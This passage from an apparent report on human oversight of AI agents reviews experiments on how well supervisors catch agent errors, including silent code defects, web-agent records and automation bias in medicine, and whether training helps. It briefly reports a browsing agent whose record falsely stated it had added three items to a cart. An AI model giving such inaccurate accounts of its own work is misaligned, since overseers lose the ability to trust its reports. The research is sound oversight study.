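If each invoice agent waits an average of 6 minutes for the clerk's attention, fan-out falls from six to three. In a test of the effect of waiting, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones. A drone waited 35 seconds on average when the operator was busy with another, but 264 seconds when the operator had not realised that it needed attention. Including these waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% reduction came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. The 67% reduction came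 with software that recommended changes to the schedule, because users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The percentages are rough, since only three people used each version.

Queues get much worse as the supervisor approaches full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result for tasks that arrive at random. If handling times vary widely, with a standard deviation equal to their mean, it reduces to

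average wait = busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × average handling time

If each problem takes 4 minutes, the average wait is 4 minutes when the clerk is busy half the time, 16 minutes at 80% and 36 minutes at 90%. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, compares this wait with how long someone has to undo the action. If the bank has half an hour to recall a payment, a clerk who is busy 90% of the time will typically reach the warning too late.

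The formula for the average wait also assumes that problems arrive independently. Agents that share a model, a supplier database or a login can all fail in the same minute. If six agents stop together, the last waits 20 minutes for the clerk, and until the clerk has opened all six, nobody knows which problem is the most serious. Similarly, a question that an agent could have answered itself may delay one that only a person can answer. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), two coding agents have paused for the same person, one of them only to ask which time zone defines a business day.

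Errors may also cluster within one agent's work, since an agent that misreads a file goes on to act on the misreading. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of coding agents and found that a model that took account of recent errors predicted later ones better than a model that ignored them. The analysis was exploratory and tested the predictions on only 52 errors, but it suggests that a clerk who finds one error should check the agent's later work more closely.

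A busy reviewer has a reason to do the opposite. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer opens a draft only if the chance that it contains an error exceeds

θ ÷ (κ × K)

where θ is the cost of delaying everyone else's work, κ the reviewer's skill at finding errors and K the cost of an error that gets through. In one calculation, risky drafts became more common, the queue grew, and the threshold rose from 11% to 33%. The reviewer stopped checking drafts with a one-in-five chance of being wrong, without any lapse of attention, because checking them would have held up too much other work. Training can lower the threshold by raising κ, and so can hiring a second reviewer, which reduces θ.

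### Supervising a system that does the task better

A more basic objection is that people cannot supervise a system that is better than they are. Sterz and colleagues note that developers build many AI systems specifically to outdo human experts. According to *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, experts with doctorates correctly answer about 65% of the doctoral-level science questions in GPQA, while the leading model correctly answers about 94%. If supervisors have to know the right answer to recognise a wrong one, they should not be correcting a system that knows more than they do.

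The argument is sound for a supervisor who redoes the whole task and overrules the agent whenever their answers differ. If the agent is right 95% of the time and the clerk 80%, this policy lowers accuracy to 80%. But a supervisor can instead overrule the agent only when there are strong signs of an error. Suppose the same clerk catches half of the agent's 50 errors in 1,000 actions and wrongly stops 1% of its correct actions. With the earlier rates of repair and damage, errors fall from 50 to about 29, even though the clerk does the task worse than the agent.

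*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of people taking advice from an AI system. When the system is more accurate than the person, leaning towards acceptance improves the results, and the improvement grows as the person gets better at telling good advice from bad. The paper also examines an arrangement where one person and the system answer a question independently and a second person settles any disagreement. By its formula, two people who are each right 90% of the time and a system that is right 95% of the time are together right 98% of the time. If the people are right only 80% of the time, the combination is right 94% of the time, slightly worse than the system alone. These figures assume that the people and the system make mistakes independently and that the second person is as accurate on disputed cases as on others. The second assumption is optimistic,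 since disputed cases tend to be hard.

Ability at the task matters less if checking is easier than doing. Adding up an invoice again, comparing a bank account number with the supplier's record or running a test on a piece of code takes little of the skill that produced the work. Omissions are much harder to catch. When an agent reports that it has found every unpaid invoice, the report doesn't show any it overlooked, so the clerk must search the mailbox again. Checking is also no easier than doing when the result depends on judgement, such as whether a disputed delivery justifies withholding payment. A supervisor who is worse than the agent at such judgements should rarely overrule it.

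Bartolucci and Vivo state that using AI saves human effort only if review, plus the expected time spent correcting errors that review misses, takes less time than doing the task by hand. In their example, review takes half an hour, and 15% of drafts contain a missed error that takes an average of 2 hours 20 minutes to correct. The average total is 51 minutes per task, compared with an hour by hand. If review took 40 minutes and caught no more errors, doing the task by hand would be quicker.

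Software can take over many of the easy checks. A program can recalculate totals, find duplicate invoice numbers and hold any payment to a changed bank account, and repetition does not make it less accurate. Language models can also compare some documents. When Peh and colleagues gave a model a source document and a draft with planted errors, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. Such checks need something to compare the work with, so they cannot detect a false invoice if the purchase order is false too.

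Automatic checks also change what the clerk should review. Suppose they remove 8 of the 10 errors in 1,000 actions. A clerk who still reviews everything, with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, will repair 1 or 2 errors and spoil about 10 correct actions. This estimate is generous, because the remaining errors are rarer and probably harder to see. It would be better to give the clerk a short list. If software can pick out 50 doubtful actions that include both remaining errors, the clerk will on average repair 1.4 errors and spoil 0.5 correct actions.

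Some agents make it easier to draw up such a list than others. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records and calculated how many cases a clinician would have to review to bring overall accuracy to 76%. Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. A hospital that chose the slightly more accurate agent would therefore need its clinicians to review about a third more cases.

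## Experiments on whether people catch an agent's errors

A clerk who catches 80% of an agent's errors, as in the worked examples, would do better than most people have done in experiments. Participants commonly missed about half of the errors or more when nothing pointed to them, and many still felt sure of their work. Only a few experiments have used AI agents, and they are small. More research, most of it older, has tested people who receive a single suggestion from an AI system and then decide for themselves.

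### Silent defects in an agent's code

The experiment closest to a supervisor's job comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed. Participants had to get the code through automatic checks before handing it over, and the researchers told them the checks covered only basic functions. The code with the silent defect passed these checks, while the visibly failing code did not and came with a comment explaining what was wrong. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had turned out.

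One task was to compute a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. To catch the error, a participant had to read the code closely, or think of entering a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero.

Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did some checking beyond the required minimum, so laziness does not explain the misses, but much of that checking could not have exposed the defect.

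| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

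Participants checked better in the second round, though not more often. They produced evidence of the defect in 20 tasks, up from 15 in the first round, and recognised it in 19, up from 11. Seeing their earlier results may have caused the improvement. One participant who had unexpectedly failed a task said they then suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. But everyone saw their results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice. The kind of defect also mattered. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another, so a different choice of defects could have produced a very different average.

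More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An employer choosing someone to supervise an invoice agent might therefore do better with a person who knows accounts than with a person who uses agents every day. The evidence is weak because participants rated their own skill and the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

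A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed silent defects in 12 of 24 tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all task orders, participants fixed 39% of silent defects before encountering a visible failure and 40% after. If the effect is real, people supervising an agent that usually works well will quickly lose the caution that its last mistake produced.

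### Confidence and detection

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) in which they had missed the silent defect. After they learned their results, average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second, even though 26 of the 36 participants had failed to fix the first silent defect. A manager will therefore learn little by asking staff whether they are sure.

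Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. Comparing ratings between people did not show who had checked more. This gives some support to the idea that people can judge their own attention, so a supervisor who feels they have been less careful than usual may be right.

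Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Part of the difference is probably the time spent repairing the defect after finding it. The researchers also used smart glasses to record eye movements and a watch to record heart and breathing measures. Neither gave a reliable sign that someone was about to miss an error.

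A larger experiment found a similar gap. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model, half of which were wrong. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that a program's result must meet. The programmers identified 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 2.49 for the clerk in the worked examples.

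Most of the assertions came with a written explanation, but explanations did not improve accuracy overall. The programmers judged less accurately when the explanation was poor than when it was good, and a poor explanation left them more confident than no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). This matters for approval prompts because an agent that has misunderstood an invoice may still give a fluent explanation. The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to see.

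### Checking a web-browsing agent

An agent's record of its steps should give a supervisor more reliable evidence to check than an explanation. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three Microsoft studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks on websites and records each step in text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

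In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant believed a statement in the record that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when it had added only two. Participants found the records long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

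The second study tested three ways of summarising the record of a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they had a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% when they had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took longest with the checklist. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart mostly shows the agent's plan, and a sensible plan can still go wrong at one step. The study used different tasks for each kind of summary, so some of the differences may come from the tasks.

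For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and added highlights, prepared by hand, that guided people to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the plain record and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table can be worked out from the percentages and averages the researchers published.

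| | Plain record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The new interface made participants faster when they correctly found an error (g = −0.65), but it raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1% (g = 0.18). It also made them more confident when they missed an error (g = 0.85). These estimates are rough because the study had so few participants, and the plausible range for the gain in speed includes zero.

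Participants recognised the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as with the old one, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting two more correct answers. In an office, that would prevent some needless corrections but no additional bad payments. The researchers suspect that the interface's green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The interface displayed a check mark beside a requirement even when the agent's record wrongly stated that the agent had met it.

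### Older experiments on wrong advice

The best-known medical experiment on automation bias with AI predates today's agents. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

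According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced group had only five people, who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

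These falls probably overstate the harm that wrong advice does. They are measured against cases with right suggestions, not against unaided reading, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients. On this view, the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work.

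Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the false markings, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so a small effect on the very experienced readers could have gone unnoticed.

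An AI system can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast screenings with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the system failed to mark, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the system. A clerk who checks only the entries that an agent marks as doubtful could miss errors in the same way.

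In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their diagnostic accuracy about equally in both cases. Wrong advice from a model also misled physicians who had completed an AI literacy course. A clerk might therefore accept a false entry as readily from a trusted colleague as from an agent, and adding a second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may not help much.

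### Where people add something and where they subtract

Experiments that measure only how many errors people catch don't count the times people change correct work and make it wrong. Other experiments compare the final results of people alone, AI systems alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used AI systems that did not generate text or images. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

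The average combines two opposite patterns. When people alone were better than the AI system, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI system was better, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with the same interface and equally accurate AI systems.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
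| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves or the system. The results from the hotel review experiment support the theoretical point that a weaker supervisor should rarely overrule a stronger agent. Participants accepted enough of the system's answers to do much better than they would have alone, but their corrections still lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

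The kind of task mattered too. Combinations did worse than the better performer when people chose between set options (g = −0.27), as they do when approving or rejecting an agent's draft. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), though not clearly different from zero. The overall loss may also have been shrinking, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect in either direction.

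Newer experiments with generative AI do not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, synthesized 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second result comes from only 171 comparisons because most experimenters never measured how well the AI did alone. An employer can make the same omission by checking that clerks work better with an agent but not whether their corrections improve on the agent's own work.

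Results were better when people and AI systems divided the work. This finding was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the synthesis, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Both syntheses combine many measures of performance, including speed and quality, so neither shows what share of errors supervisors catch.

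### Experiments in which people and AI did well together

The most impressive results come from medical trials with real patients. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial called MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Later analysis found that both methods cleared healthy women equally well, so the extra detections did not come simply from flagging more women. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when software pointed out possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it.

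Neither trial measured how often doctors caught the software's mistakes, but both show that people and AI systems can work well together under the ordinary pressures of a hospital. Sánchez suggests that it helps when software points to a particular spot that a doctor can inspect quickly. Checking a complete diagnosis is harder, because it takes much the same reasoning as making one. When 50 physicians worked through written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, barely above the 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

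The form of the help also matters in office work. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had to choose which legal provision it broke, sometimes with faulty help from an AI system. Some participants received a conventional recommendation with an explanation. Others received "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against the options and leaves the person to weigh it. When the AI system was wrong, the rate of choosing the right provision was 28 percentage points higher with evaluative AI than with the conventional recommendation.

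Showing people more than one of an AI system's answers is not enough by itself to help them catch its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI system had low confidence and people's help would have been most valuable. Showing people the system's top two answers made them much more accurate when its preferred answer was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and direct exposure to the system's answers led them to adopt the wrong one more often than not.

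Forming an opinion before seeing an AI system's may offer some protection against its errors. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts who had already rated teaching videos to assess an AI system's ratings of them, some of which contained planted errors. The experts noticed 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI system was wrong and 17% where it was right. The wrong ratings therefore did limited damage, but the experts also made little use of the right ones. A clerk who decides what an invoice should say before opening the agent's draft might gain the same protection, but much of the work would be done twice.

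### From the laboratory to the office

Employers should not treat any of these hit rates as a forecast of how their own staff will perform. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The studies of agents also had few participants, many of them young programmers or employees of one kind of company, so they are weak evidence about workers such as a payments clerk in their fifties who has dealt with the same suppliers for 20 years.

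The most serious difference is the error rate. Half of the answers in the last Microsoft study were wrong, as were half of the assertions and almost a third of the later mammogram suggestions. An invoice agent might be wrong once in 100 actions, and the prevalence effect would then raise the share of errors that people miss. Adding reviewers may not help. In one version of the experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), 10% of the images contained a target. Individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining several people's judgements raised the miss rate further.

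Frequent errors also make people warier. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed in 10%, 30% or 50% of its demonstrations. Participants then bid to use the tool in a task that paid 50 cents for success. The average bid fell from 27 cents to 24 and then 21 as the failure rate rose. Someone who has just watched an agent fail repeatedly is likely to be warier than someone whose agent has worked well for months. For both reasons, experiments may make supervisors look better at catching errors than they are at work.

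Other features of the experiments probably make people look worse at catching errors than they would be at work. Participants did not know the systems well, had little time and lost nothing if they missed an error. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more carefully if the stakes were high. A clerk who might have to explain a missing €40,000 has a stronger reason to open the invoice, and knows what that supplier's invoices usually look like. These experiments don't show whether such advantages outweigh the effect of rare errors.

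The sessions were also short, typically about an hour, so they could not show how supervisors change over several months. A supervisor may learn where an agent makes errors, or may stop checking because errors are so rare.

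## Experiments on whether training helps

A fair test of a course for supervisors needs two groups that differ only in whether they took it. Both groups check the same mixture of right and wrong work, and the experimenter counts how many wrong and how many right items each group rejects. Few studies of AI training do all of this. In three trials in Pakistan, every participating doctor received a course, so the results show how trained doctors perform but not whether the course changed anything. In studies with an untrained group, short lessons have changed people's knowledge and habits, and sometimes their level of suspicion, more clearly than their ability to tell good output from bad. There is better evidence for practice in which the system fails, although that evidence comes from small, older experiments on industrial control.

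### Three trials with trained doctors

The Lahore University of Management Sciences led all three trials. In the trial of faulty advice, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. They had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* gives the entry requirement as at least 10 hours of training. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

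Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence they gave for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group given error-free advice and 73.3% in the group given partly faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. Accuracy on the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

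These averages may understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on a doctor who reads it. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the errors didn't lower scores on the other cases, the loss on the faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice, but it cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the trial's public registration, confirms that all the doctors were to complete training beforehand and that both groups would have the model, so the groups differed only in the errors in the model's advice. Untrained doctors might have lost more than the 14 points the trained doctors lost, or the same number.

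The second trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether access to a model helps doctors who have learned to use one. The researchers randomly assigned 60 trained doctors to work with or without a model, and 58 finished. Doctors with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 points after adjustment. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

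The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so on average the doctors did not get its full benefit. But the Lahore university (LUMS) reported that doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. A course that taught doctors to recognise such cases could be very valuable, but this trial did not test whether its course had done so.

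Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, registered the trial as a comparison of trained doctors with and without ChatGPT-4o. Because both groups had the AI education, the design does not support the summary's claim that the result is evidence of a critical need for it.

Comparing the Lahore trial with the American trial, whose doctors were untrained, gives only weak evidence that training helps. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that access to GPT-4 raised the American doctors' scores by only two points. The gain in Lahore, where the doctors had taken a course, was more than ten times as large. But the Lahore doctors scored only 43% without the model, which left far more room for improvement, and the two trials tested different doctors in different health systems. Sánchez mentions poor prompting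 as a possible reason for the small American gain, but this explanation is untested.

With a small change, the researchers could have tested the course itself while still training every doctor. They could have randomly assigned the doctors to work through the cases either before or after the course, with the same faulty recommendations for everyone.

### Nudges on top of training

The third trial changed what the doctors saw on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026), 72 doctors trained in AI considered six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that had been inserted deliberately. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a nudge, a cue that steers people's attention without restricting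 their choices.

The nudge had two parts. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, shown to doctors so that they would start with realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

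This result is useful to an employer who has already paid for training, since it suggests that better information at the moment of decision can add to whatever a course achieves. The trial can't show that nudges could replace the course, because it included no untrained doctors. The 7.6 points are an average over correct and faulty recommendations, so the doctors may have rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice, or both.

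The traffic light also did part of the checking, so a doctor who found an error by looking harder at a case marked red might have missed it without the light. If all three rating models missed a mistake, the doctor could see a green light beside it, much as users of Microsoft's web-browsing agent saw green check marks beside requirements it had not met. A second model's rating might help a clerk supervising an invoice agent choose which drafts to open first, but finding more errors with that help should not count as evidence that the clerk has become better at spotting them.

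### West Point cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared people who had received relevant education with people who had not, but did not assign that education. The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education. Cadets take courses in military decision-making and learn the basics of AI.

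Participants had a few seconds to look at an aircraft and decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. Switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice counted as automation bias, and rejecting the AI's correct advice counted as algorithm aversion. The researchers looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could verify the answer.

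| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% of cases | 9.0% of cases |
| Rejected the AI's correct advice | 44.4% of cases | 45.1% of cases |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 59% | 36% |
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |

The first two rows are shares of all cases, whether the advice was right or wrong. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at cases with wrong advice and adjusted for several differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

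The researchers suspect that military education produced this gap, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at identifying aircraft before they received any advice, and people who can see the right answer have less reason to accept wrong advice. They also took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. The statistical adjustment covered practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and background in AI, but not the year, the country or whatever leads a person to apply to West Point and be admitted. In the adjusted analysis, background in AI did not predict automation bias, which is some evidence against the idea that learning about AI made the difference.

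The cadets were no readier than the public to accept correct advice. They changed their answers less often whoever was advising them, so part of their advantage may have been a general reluctance to change their minds. But they switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still being tested (4.6%), while the public made almost no distinction. This suggests that the cadets paid attention to evidence of reliability when they were given it, but staff checking an invoice agent's entries get no such warning about the wrong ones.

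### Short lessons in AI literacy

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a small randomised experiment in which a lesson increased pupils' caution but not their skill. The 36 Estonian pupils, all in their last year of school, each read one of two texts. One briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other also explained how it works and what its limitations are, gave advice on using it, and showed pictures of its mistakes. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text. All the pupils then tried to solve eight mathematical puzzles, each with a suggested solution from ChatGPT. Four of the suggestions were wrong.

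| | Brief introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) calculated from these averages | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The improvement in the first row was small enough to be chance, but the increase in rejections of correct suggestions was statistically significant. In signal detection terms, the pupils who read the longer text lowered their threshold for rejecting a suggestion, so they rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect ones. With so few pupils, the fall in d′ does not show that the text made them worse at telling the two apart, but there is no sign that it made them better. They still reported learning more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

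Across both groups, pupils rejected a wrong suggestion 69 times but then found the right answer themselves only 22 times. Similarly, a clerk who rejects a wrong entry but can't work out the correct one has prevented an error without finishing the job.

Earlier experiments had more encouraging results. In one that Puppart and Aru describe, a short written warning that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. In another, five minutes of reading reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. One possible reason for the first result is that people learned from the warning where to be suspicious. A clerk who knows that an agent often misreads credit notes has a reason to open them, while a general warning that AI makes mistakes wouldn't help the clerk choose which documents to open. The earlier experiments also used simulated AI systems,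 which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

Longer teaching that included practice worked somewhat better in a French school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed common faults in a chatbot's answers. Then, in small groups, they practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

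The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others, while both groups accepted good prompts about equally often. When the trained pupils accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their final marks were modestly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. Their d′, a measure of how well they told good prompts from poor ones, was higher too (0.53 against 0.28), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

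Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it, and did less to help them notice errors. The result is tentative because attendance depended on the school timetable, and the groups may have differed in scientific ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which could have raised or lowered the average.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested training in how to question a language model. It focused on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. This matters to supervisors because an agent asked to confirm a suspicion may simply repeat it. Sixty adults ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final answer, twice before training and twice after. Everyone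 watched a video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general rules for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to keep their own assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence.

The specialised training did not make people's final rankings more accurate than the general training did, and it did not reduce the share of users' mistakes that reappeared in the model's advice. But it made the model much less likely to place a wrong item at exactly the position the user had given it. Since both groups received training, the experiment provides little evidence on the value of training compared with none.

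Training looks more effective in studies that use questionnaires. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who took part in a role-playing exercise about how language models learn rated their AI literacy higher than 133 people in a control group did. Trust in AI fell in both groups. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults to see an animation, a set of images or neither, then asked how willing they were to put health questions to ChatGPT. Those who saw the animation or the images were less willing to ask risky questions and about as willing as the others to ask safer ones. A good course should produce this selective caution, but the study relied on people's stated intentions and didn't test whether they could recognise a wrong answer.

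Self-ratings are a poor substitute for watching people work. In the French school, pupils' ratings of their own thinking and of their use of AI predicted neither how they handled the chatbot nor their marks. An employer who surveys staff after a course could therefore conclude that it worked even though staff still miss the same false invoices.

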